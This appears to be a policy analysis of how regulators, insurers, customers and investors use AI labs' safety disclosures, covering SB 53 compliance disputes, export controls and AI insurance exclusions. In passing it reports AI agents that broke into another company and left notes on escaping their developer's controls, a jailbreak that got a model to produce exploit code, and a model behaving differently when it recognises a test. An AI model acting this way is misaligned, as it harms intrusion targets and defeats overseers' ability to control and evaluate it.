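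OpenAI seems to have used a different standard of proof for each condition. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but for autonomy it relied on the fact that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in tests. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. The framework may allow different standards, but readers couldn't see the difference from the "High" label.

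The timing of the clarification also weakens OpenAI's position. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who also criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. SB 53 would have made that easy, because a developer may change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. OpenAI needed to follow this procedure if the system card changed the framework's meaning, but not if it only explained what the framework already meant.

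Good faith could help OpenAI against a charge of making false statements, because that ban exempts statements that are honest and reasonable. The exemption doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a court could accept that OpenAI sincerely misread its own text and still find a violation, although the sincerity might reduce the fine.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its response is not evidence for either side.

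The attack on Hugging Face revived the February dispute in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, covers the dispute and mentions no enforcement action. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the attack, as High, and the agents had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about the Critical standard but promised a technical report. The attack can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February, because different models carried it out. The attack did make it much harder for OpenAI to argue again that a model lacks long-range autonomy.

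Critics also asked whether the attack proved that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold in its framework, which requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Johnston thought a plain reading put the agents above the threshold, but he acknowledged that the wording left room for doubt. The definition refers to zero-days "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws exploited in this attack included the most serious type, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

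The framework has not been voluntary in California since SB 53 took effect, though Nolan's July article calls it voluntary. Whether a company has broken the law can now depend on a phrase such as "in conjunction with".

### Disclosures as evidence

States without a frontier AI law can still act on a disclosure. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. The signatories, who did not include California's attorney general, relied on general consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which they said OpenAI "may have violated".

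In their letter, the attorneys general quoted OpenAI's own account of the incident, in which the company said its internal evaluation prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". They used the quotation both when asking OpenAI to preserve records of such tests and when asking it to stop running them until it could show that it had them under control. They also used material that OpenAI hadn't volunteered. Hugging Face had reported more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, and Reuters' sources had described notes in which an agent apparently told future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls.

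In their letter, the attorneys general listed 11 categories of material and warned that OpenAI could face sanctions in any later lawsuit if it failed to preserve them, though the letter was not a court order. The categories covered earlier intrusions and employees' safety concerns as well as the attack itself. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

Officials who act on an early disclosure can repeat its mistakes. The letter repeated OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, which was that they wanted to steal an answer key. METR's investigators disputed that explanation three weeks later. The agents had still broken into another company, so the reasons for concern remained, but the correction could change which records an investigator should ask for first.

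Disclosing the incident exposed OpenAI to legal risk, but silence would not have avoided it, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and officials could have demanded the records. Disclosure adds more legal risk when the lab is the only party that knows about an incident.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading safety claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the commission doesn't have to prove intent. A lab could therefore violate Section 5 by claiming "Our safeguards block every known jailbreak" when it knows of one they don't block. A vague claim such as "We take safety seriously" would be much harder to disprove. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first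 deceptive claim under Section 5, but it can seek an order restricting the company's future conduct, and then fines if the company breaks the order.

*We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face attack. In September, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, while Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the disclosure can't have started the inquiry, although it may have given investigators a new subject. These reports don't establish that the FTC has found a deceptive claim.

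The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power is useful when a disclosure leaves something out, because officials can ask about the missing test or date and penalise a false answer without having to prove that a published statement was false.

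However, officials need to know enough to ask the right question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identifies a weakness in Article 55(1)(c), the Act's incident-reporting duty for the most capable models. The duty applies to a "serious incident", and it is unclear what that term covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

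### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, in its most drastic action against a frontier model, the American government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

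Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses of Fable 5's safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company told the public at launch that testers had found no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of attempts. It also said that perfect resistance was probably impossible, that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

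According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came because the government had learned of a separate discovery reported by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

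This evidence suggests that the bypass triggered the controls, not Anthropic's candour. It comes mostly from Anthropic, because the government's letter didn't detail its concern. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites an administration official who confirmed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had notified Amodei of the controls, but it relies on Anthropic's account of the bypass's role. Officials may have worried more about the bypass because Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as so capable, but no public evidence shows this. Amazon's researchers could have found the bypass even if Anthropic had admitted nothing.

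Anthropic's admissions did not protect it either. The company had predicted narrow jailbreaks, and by its account the government withdrew the model over one. Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The objection is strong if the bypass was as minor as the company claims, but outsiders would need Amazon's report and the government's reasoning to judge that.

Anthropic later proposed a way to compare jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each one on four questions:

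- How much further does it take an attacker than tools that are already available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could someone find it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores low on the first question. A shared scale would give officials a better basis for action than the word "jailbreak", which covers anything from a harmless answer to a working attack on a bank. Labs would also have an interest in how the scale is set, so regulators should be able to repeat the scoring themselves.

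The restrictions ended through negotiation. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick described a much vaguer goal than repairing a safeguard, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

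Critics of the order object to this lack of rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. They add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model too, and that this pressure also ended after informal talks. The Cato Institute notes that Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate".

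A lab that expects officials to act on incomplete evidence has a reason to show them its tests early, as Anthropic promised to do, but also a reason to avoid publishing weaknesses that officials might misunderstand. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Such a process would let a lab predict how officials would treat a weakness before disclosing it.

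### Whether fines reward vague promises

Penalties for false statements should make disclosures more credible. A lab that promises a test before every release risks a fine each time it skips one, which a careful lab would rarely do. The promise therefore costs a careless lab more in expected fines, and Spence's signaling model requires this difference for a signal to be credible. But fines also give any lab a reason to make weaker promises, such as "We will test as appropriate," that are almost impossible to violate.

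Suppose two labs each release 20 models or updates a year. The careful lab would break a precise testing promise on 10% of releases, or twice a year, and the careless lab on 50%, or ten times. The state proves half of the violations and fines the lab $1 million for each. The promise then costs the careful lab an average of $1 million a year and the careless lab $5 million. If the fine is $10 million, the averages rise to $10 million and $50 million. A lab makes the promise only if the trust it gains from customers and regulators is worth more to it than the fines.

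| Value of being trusted | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million a year | Only the careful lab makes the promise | Neither lab does |
| $20 million a year | Both labs do | Only the careful lab does |

If a fine is too small, careless labs make the same promises as careful ones, and readers learn nothing from them. Too large a fine leads careful labs to use vague wording as well. Trust is probably worth far more than $3 million a year to a company with billions in revenue, so California's $1 million maximum looks more likely to be too small than too large. Legal costs and bad publicity could still make a violation cost much more than the fine.

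Some evidence supports the worry that fines lead companies to make vaguer safety commitments. Calvin considers Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its voluntary policy. Fines could explain the difference, but a company might also separate the documents to keep a changing research policy apart from a legal filing. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had a defence because the wording was ambiguous, and a single clear condition would have removed that defence.

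But the same dispute shows that vague wording can also expose a lab to accusations. If OpenAI's framework had said plainly that the safeguards were required only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. A lab that fears fines can protect itself with a narrow promise instead of a vague one. The narrow promise is also better for readers, who can see what it excludes and check whether the lab kept it.

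Regulators can also limit vagueness without raising fines. California's ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so vague wording isn't a complete defence if it leaves a false impression. New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks addresses vagueness more directly, because a company can't avoid a violation by leaving out a promise that the law requires. However, detailed requirements can oblige labs to keep running a test after better ones appear.

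The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says the level of detail in frameworks is one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It defends the basic approach of SB 53 on the grounds that AI changes quickly. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence can help them write better laws later. The report considers SB 53 insufficient, however, and recommends stronger capacity for evaluating models and more complete reporting of serious incidents.

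Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in how regulators use disclosures. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' confidential reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. The argument for learning from disclosures may still be sound, but it depends on officials checking what they receive. The report is not independent evidence that they will, because its contributors now work on both sides of the process.

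## How insurers use safety disclosures

Insurers can refuse to cover a lab, charge it more or attach conditions to its policy, though they can't fine it for a false statement. A lab's safety disclosures ought to help them choose, but there appears to be no public evidence that any insurer sets its prices according to labs' published frameworks, system cards or threshold announcements. Insurers that sell specialist AI policies often rely on tests of the system they are covering, and many others have obtained the option to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

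### Who buys the insurance

A lab needs insurance against claims that its model caused harm. A business that uses the model needs insurance for harm its service does to customers and for damage to its own operations. One failure can affect both the lab and the business. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the customer may sue the shop, and the shop may try to recover the money from the lab.

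Most of these companies hold ordinary policies that were written without AI in mind and neither explicitly include nor exclude losses from it. Insurers call this **silent cover**. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. The business examples in the table mostly come from *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, and the lab examples are illustrations. Whether a policy would pay depends on its wording.

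| Policy | Claim involving a business that uses AI | Claim involving a lab |
|---|---|---|
| General liability: injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms | A self-driving vehicle injures someone | A family says a chatbot encouraged a suicide |
| Errors and omissions: mistakes in professional or technical services | An AI-based service fails and costs a client money | A faulty model update disrupts a customer's business |
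| Cyber: data breaches, attacks and some outages | A logistics platform fails and interrupts deliveries | A hacker steals users' conversations |
| Directors and officers: claims against a company's leaders | Investors say the company overstated its AI capabilities | Investors say executives concealed a safety problem |

Labs have struggled to buy enough insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* summarises a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. A lab that insures itself still has a financial reason to prevent accidents, but no outside underwriter examines its precautions.

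### What an underwriter has to estimate

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and at what price. She has to estimate how often claims will occur, how large they will be, and how correlated they are with each other.

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of losses multiplied by their severity. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In 1,000 simulated requests, it wrongly pays out five times, and the average mistake costs $200. The expected loss is 0.5% × 100,000 × $200, or $100,000 a year. But with only 1,000 trials, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.16%, so the expected loss could be between about $30,000 and $230,000. More trials would narrow the range.

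A system card can help an insurer a little in estimating how often claims will occur, since it may report how often the model's answers are made up or jailbreaks succeed. But the lab didn't test the shop's version of the system, so a 2% error rate on the lab's questions could correspond to a much higher or lower rate at the shop.

An underwriter can learn from a threshold announcement that a model may be able to contribute to far larger losses than earlier models could, but not how likely those losses are. This information may not change the premium much. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it needs to know the chance that a claim will reach the limit. Many victims of a cyberattack would also never learn which model the attacker had used, so the lab's insurer would receive no claim from them.

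Correlation between claims is the hardest to estimate from a disclosure. An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year, expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw would affect every one of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected payout is still $10 million, but a $1 billion loss would use up 100 years of premiums set at that level.

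Real insurers face something between these extremes. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He worries more about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

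An insurer has to ask its policyholders whether they depend on a model, because a system card can't show how many of them do. An incident report may be more useful, because it can show which safeguard failed and whether every customer relied on it. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model providers and to track their total AI risk across all policies. An insurer that follows this advice has less reason to study a lab's disclosures, because it no longer pays for the failures they would help it foresee.

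Claims history, which underwriters normally rely on, is also a poor guide to future AI losses. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Losses from chatbots in 2024 are little help in predicting losses from agents that can move money or change software in 2026. This is the best argument for giving test results and safety disclosures more weight in insurance than they have now.

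### How careful developers end up uninsured

Adverse selection affects insurance too, because an insurer that can't check developers' precautions has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium.

Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and have expected losses of $2 million a year, while the other half are careless and have expected losses of $10 million. Each would pay up to $2 million more than its expected loss to avoid uncertainty, so a careful developer would pay at most $4 million and a careless one $12 million. Assume also that insurers have no expenses and make no profit.

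1. The insurer can't tell the developers apart, so it charges everyone the average expected loss, $6 million.
2. Careful developers won't pay more than $4 million, so they leave.
3. Only careless developers remain, and the premium rises to $10 million.

Careful developers now go without insurance, even though they would pay more for it than it costs to provide. A careful developer with an expected loss of $2 million might pay up to $4 million for insurance. If a credible audit costs $1 million, the developer can prove its expected loss and buy insurance for $2 million, spending $3 million in total. An audit that cost more than $2 million would not be worth buying.

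The audit also has to be hard for a careless developer to pass. A careless developer that passed would save $8 million, because its premium would be $2 million instead of $10 million. It would therefore spend $1 million on the audit if its chance of passing were better than one in eight. If the chance were one in four, all the careless developers would apply. One careless developer would then pass for every four careful ones, and the average expected loss among those that passed would be $3.6 million. A careful developer would pay $4.6 million including the audit, so it would leave again.

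The market doesn't always break down. If careful developers made up three quarters of the industry, the common premium would be 0.75 × $2 million + 0.25 × $10 million, or $4 million, and the careful developers would be willing to stay. An insurer can also separate its customers by, for instance, offering a lower premium to companies that agree to pay the first few million dollars of any loss themselves, which appeals more to a developer that expects few accidents.

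A published system card could replace an audit only if insurers could verify it and careless developers could not produce one that looked just as good. An audit can stay confidential, so a lab can show an underwriter test results that would be dangerous to publish. A lab that publishes little detail may therefore still have a well-informed insurer.

### Certificates and simulated failures

Some insurers test the system themselves or ask someone else to do it. The Wall Street Journal report describes insurers that price policies by simulating how often an AI system makes mistakes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such test scores in place of the claims history they lack, and compare the approach to penetration testing in cyber insurance, in which specialists try to break into a company's computers before criminals do.

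The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the applicant's controls with technical tests. Testers may, for example, try to make a customer-service agent reveal another customer's data, invent a policy, produce abusive text or issue a refund it should refuse.

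These tests suit the refund example because a tester can repeat the same situation thousands of times and count the failures. They are much less informative about a catastrophe that might occur once in many years. An agent that fails none of 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%.

A certificate for an agent applies to a particular product with its safeguards on, whereas a lab's threshold announcement usually concerns what the underlying model could do if those safeguards failed. A company can have a well-tested customer-service agent that runs on a model in the "Critical" category, and an underwriter who covers only the company's refund mistakes may reasonably care more about the certificate than about the model's category.

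Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and Trout and colleagues hope AI standards can play a similar role. AIUC has an interest in the comparison because it writes the standard and sells AI insurance, and several of its staff helped write the paper. Its certificates will deserve more trust once there is evidence that certified companies have fewer or smaller claims. A lab may also replace the model behind an agent several times a year, whereas an electrical appliance changes little after it leaves the factory, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their evaluations regularly.

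### Exclusions and scarce cover in late 2026

Most American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
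- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk's exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content such as text, images or code. The broadest form applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI, so a small contribution from AI may be enough to exclude a loss. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

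Rosanes also reports the best available count of exclusions, which comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Trades Coverage searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia. There had been none in mid-2025.

The 2,369 records are filings, so they don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer that operates nationwide may file in dozens of states, and one filing may apply to a single policy or to thousands. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes them as general liability exclusions, but according to Rosanes's fuller account, they also cover other types of policy, including errors and omissions. The count isn't enough to support the headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative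 AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

Some insurers may never use the option to exclude AI. AI Central reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions, and a company spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. By November, however, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies as well as general liability.

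When an insurer excludes AI completely, neither the lab nor its customer gets any insurance benefit from a better safety record. A business that read every system card before choosing its supplier loses the same cover as one that chose the cheapest model.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions. In a letter to leading insurers in autumn 2026, the head of its brokerage business, Nick Studer, called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed the exclusions. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so it has good reason to want broad cover for them. The insurers' position is also reasonable, because an insurer whose policies don't mention AI may owe money for a risk it never priced. Studer accepted that autonomous agents create some new risks that brokers,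 insurers and clients need to deal with together.

Specialist policies fill only part of the gap. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Its subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, and its examples include water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide. QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act if the policyholder can show that it complies with the Act's governance rules. This cover does depend on safety practices, but on the policyholder's own compliance rather than a lab's public statements.

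None of these products comes close to what a frontier lab might need. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest labs would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He would benefit if the market grew, but Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in a passage of its prospectus reproduced by National Law Review. The company says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

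The passage is a reason for customers not to assume that an insurer backs Anthropic's promises. If Anthropic agrees to compensate a customer for losses, the payment may have to come from its own money. But companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the passage doesn't establish that Anthropic expects a catastrophe or that insurers have refused it a particular policy.

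### Disclosures that count against the policyholder

A company that applies for insurance has to answer the insurer's questions, and the insurer can later use those answers to refuse a claim. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, discusses this risk. The interviewer states that underwriters now request model cards, evaluation results, records of bias tests and procedures for human oversight. This is the most direct sign that labs' documents reach underwriters, but it comes from a journalist's question and doesn't show whether the documents affect the premium.

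If an applicant gives a false answer on an important point, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, but the rules vary by state and country. An answer can also become a **warranty**, a promise in the policy that the policyholder has to keep. Suppose a retailer truthfully writes that an employee checks every AI-approved refund above $500, then drops the check during a busy month. The insurer may refuse a claim from that month if the policy treats the statement as a continuing promise.

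Repeating a lab's safety claims in an insurance application is risky. OpenAI reported that Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in one set of tests. A business that cites this result as "our AI blocks malicious requests" is promising more than OpenAI did. It would be safer to give the figure with the model version and test date, and to name the lab as the source.

Errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies are usually "claims-made": they cover claims that arrive during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. To stop companies from buying insurance after an accident, insurers commonly exclude circumstances that the applicant already knew could lead to a claim. Suppose a lab discovers on 12 August that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital's computers. It buys a new policy on 1 September without mentioning the breach, and the hospital sues in October. The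 lab's own incident report, which gives the date of discovery, could be the insurer's best evidence that the lab knew about the breach before it bought the policy.

If a lab warns in a system card that new jailbreaks are likely, an insurer would have difficulty arguing that this general warning shows the lab knew about a specific attack the following spring. An insurer that often made this argument would also encourage its customers to write vaguer cards. Prompt disclosure can protect a policyholder, because many claims-made policies let a company report a problem before anyone sues. The policy in force at the time of the report may then cover a later lawsuit. In the hospital example, the lab should have told its existing insurer in August.

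A lab's candour can also make it harder for its customers to claim on their insurance. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers can't fully control any given output or behaviour. An insurer might quote that sentence when rejecting a customer's claim. Other policies cover only the model and purpose that the customer declared, so a customer whose supplier replaces the model needs to check that the new version is covered.

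The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September asks labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could, in some circumstances, use a safety issue reported internally under the accord to deny directors' and officers' cover. He sees such refusals as a way to enforce voluntary promises.

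An insurer might argue that executives received an engineer's warning about a flaw in a model, failed to mention it when they renewed the policy, and released the model anyway. The executives could then have to pay for their own legal defence. That possibility gives them a strong reason to fix the flaw, but also a reason to keep warnings from reaching them in writing.

The policy's terms determine which reason is stronger. Executives will want fewer reports if they can lose cover because of a report alone, but they will want to learn of problems early if they lose cover only when they hide a report or fail to act on it within a fixed time. Sacks's idea would work much better with the second kind of policy. Insurers could also agree not to hold one executive's knowledge against colleagues who didn't share it, as many directors' and officers' policies already provide.

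Companies in other fields already organise their investigations with lawsuits in mind. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) summarises a paper on workplace accidents that Haven wrote with the law firm Reed Smith. Haven and Reed Smith recommend that lawyers direct the investigation of severe incidents and restrict access to the results, which may let the employer keep those results out of court. A lab that did the same would have less to fear from its insurer, but regulators and outside researchers might learn less from its accidents.

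### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous activities safer by inspecting policyholders, enforcing safety codes and charging careless companies more. AI Central argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, since new policy terms take effect at renewal and need no legislation. Exclusions are a poor example of such regulation, however, because an insurer that won't pay for AI accidents has no financial reason to prevent them.

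*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the **moral hazard** that insurance creates. Moral hazard arises because a company that no longer bears the full cost of its accidents has less reason to avoid them. Insurers can counter it by making policyholders pay part of each loss, monitoring them, adjusting premiums to their behaviour and refusing claims when they break the rules.

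The potential gain is greatest when companies would otherwise take too little care, which they may do partly because they could never pay for the worst accident they could cause. For example, a lab with assets of $100 billion and a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $10 billion a year. But the lab can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the lab only $500 million, so a lab that looked only at its finances would reject it.

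Full insurance would make the precaution worth its $2 billion cost if the insurer could verify it, because the insurer would then cut the premium of about $10 billion by $5 billion. But the lab would not buy this policy voluntarily, since it would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. A policy limited to $50 million would have almost no effect on the lab's behaviour, because the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $250,000.

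Trout therefore believes governments would have to intervene. He favours a narrow legal requirement for major developers to insure against catastrophes. This would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others take care. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they cover, because the risk would stay with that company.

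Trout expects insurance to improve safety much less for small losses and for accidents that harm a product's own users, because companies already lose customers and face lawsuits over those. Yet specialist AI policies can most easily cover losses of this kind today, such as mistaken refunds and faulty chatbot advice, and the market is growing there first.

Trout acknowledges that critics of regulation by insurance can point to cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. AI insurers could make the same mistakes. An insurer that wants a lab's business may hesitate to demand costly safeguards, and if insurers reward labs for having a system card, labs will produce more system cards regardless of their quality.

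Trout works for AIUC, though he says the company didn't fund the research. The same commercial interest affects the later report he wrote with Koyejo and others. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the insurance industry consider that report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI unless they know someone has measured and managed the risk. His claim is too strong, because many businesses have adopted AI without that assurance, although uncertainty about liability may well have slowed them.

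A mutual would have much stronger reasons than today's insurers to study labs' safety documents, and it could make access to the unpublished versions a condition of cover. But a handful of labs can't absorb a trillion-dollar loss among themselves, so Trout and colleagues suggest adding government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Some in the industry have already called for a federal backstop. That would help compensate victims, but a lab that expects taxpayers to cover the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them, unless the government charges for the protection and inspects the lab as an insurer would.

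## How customers and investors use safety disclosures

An underwriter can ask to see a lab's unpublished test results before offering a policy. Most business customers have less bargaining power, and people who buy a lab's shares on the stock market have none, so both groups depend heavily on what the lab publishes. Customers want to know whether the product will work safely in their companies, and investors want to know whether the lab will still make money after any accidents, lawsuits and lost sales.

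### A customer's review of a model supplier

A business can take its questions in order, starting with those that are easiest to answer from public documents.

| Question | Where to look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lab design the model for this kind of work, and what are its known weaknesses? | System card | Performance on the customer's own material |
| How often will it make mistakes here? | The customer's own tests | Rare errors, and changes after an update |
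| Does the lab protect customers' data? | Security attestation, such as SOC 2 | Systems outside the report, and events after it |
| May the lab train on our data, and how long will it keep it? | Contract | Whether the lab complies |
| How much notice will we get if the model changes or disappears? | Contract | Government orders and emergencies |
| Would the lab's executives delay a product after a bad test? | Nobody outside the lab can answer | Almost everything except past conduct |

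The system card is a good place to start, but labs also use test results to sell their products. Silas Alberti, who works on evaluations at the coding start-up Cognition, told The Information that evaluations are important for "convincing customers that our products are better at their use case". Outside tests of the finished product can help correct for this bias. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots and found that Claude was one of only two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, according to The New Republic. A retailer that wants a chatbot for the public may learn more from that result than from a test of whether experts can misuse the model.

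A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. Every report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much better evidence. The customer should check which products the report includes, which failures the accountants found and which controls are left to the customer. A SOC 2 report doesn't test the quality of a model's answers, so a company can receive a favorable report even if its model invents account balances.

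Attestations describe the past, and a lab can rewrite its published policies, so a customer who wants a commitment about the future needs a contract. The contract can limit how the lab uses the customer's data, set a deadline for reporting breaches and require notice before the lab withdraws a model. Terms can differ between products from the same lab. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) describes Anthropic's consumer terms, under which the company keeps data for five years if a user allows it to train on her chats. These terms exclude business customers, but they may apply to a client's file if an employee pastes it into a personal account.

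People outside a lab can't answer some questions about its models well, and the lab itself may be unable to answer a few of them. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned more often than earlier models did that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results may be too reassuring. A customer can't correct for this by reading the system card more carefully, but can limit the harm by restricting which files the model can open and which actions it can take without an employee's approval.

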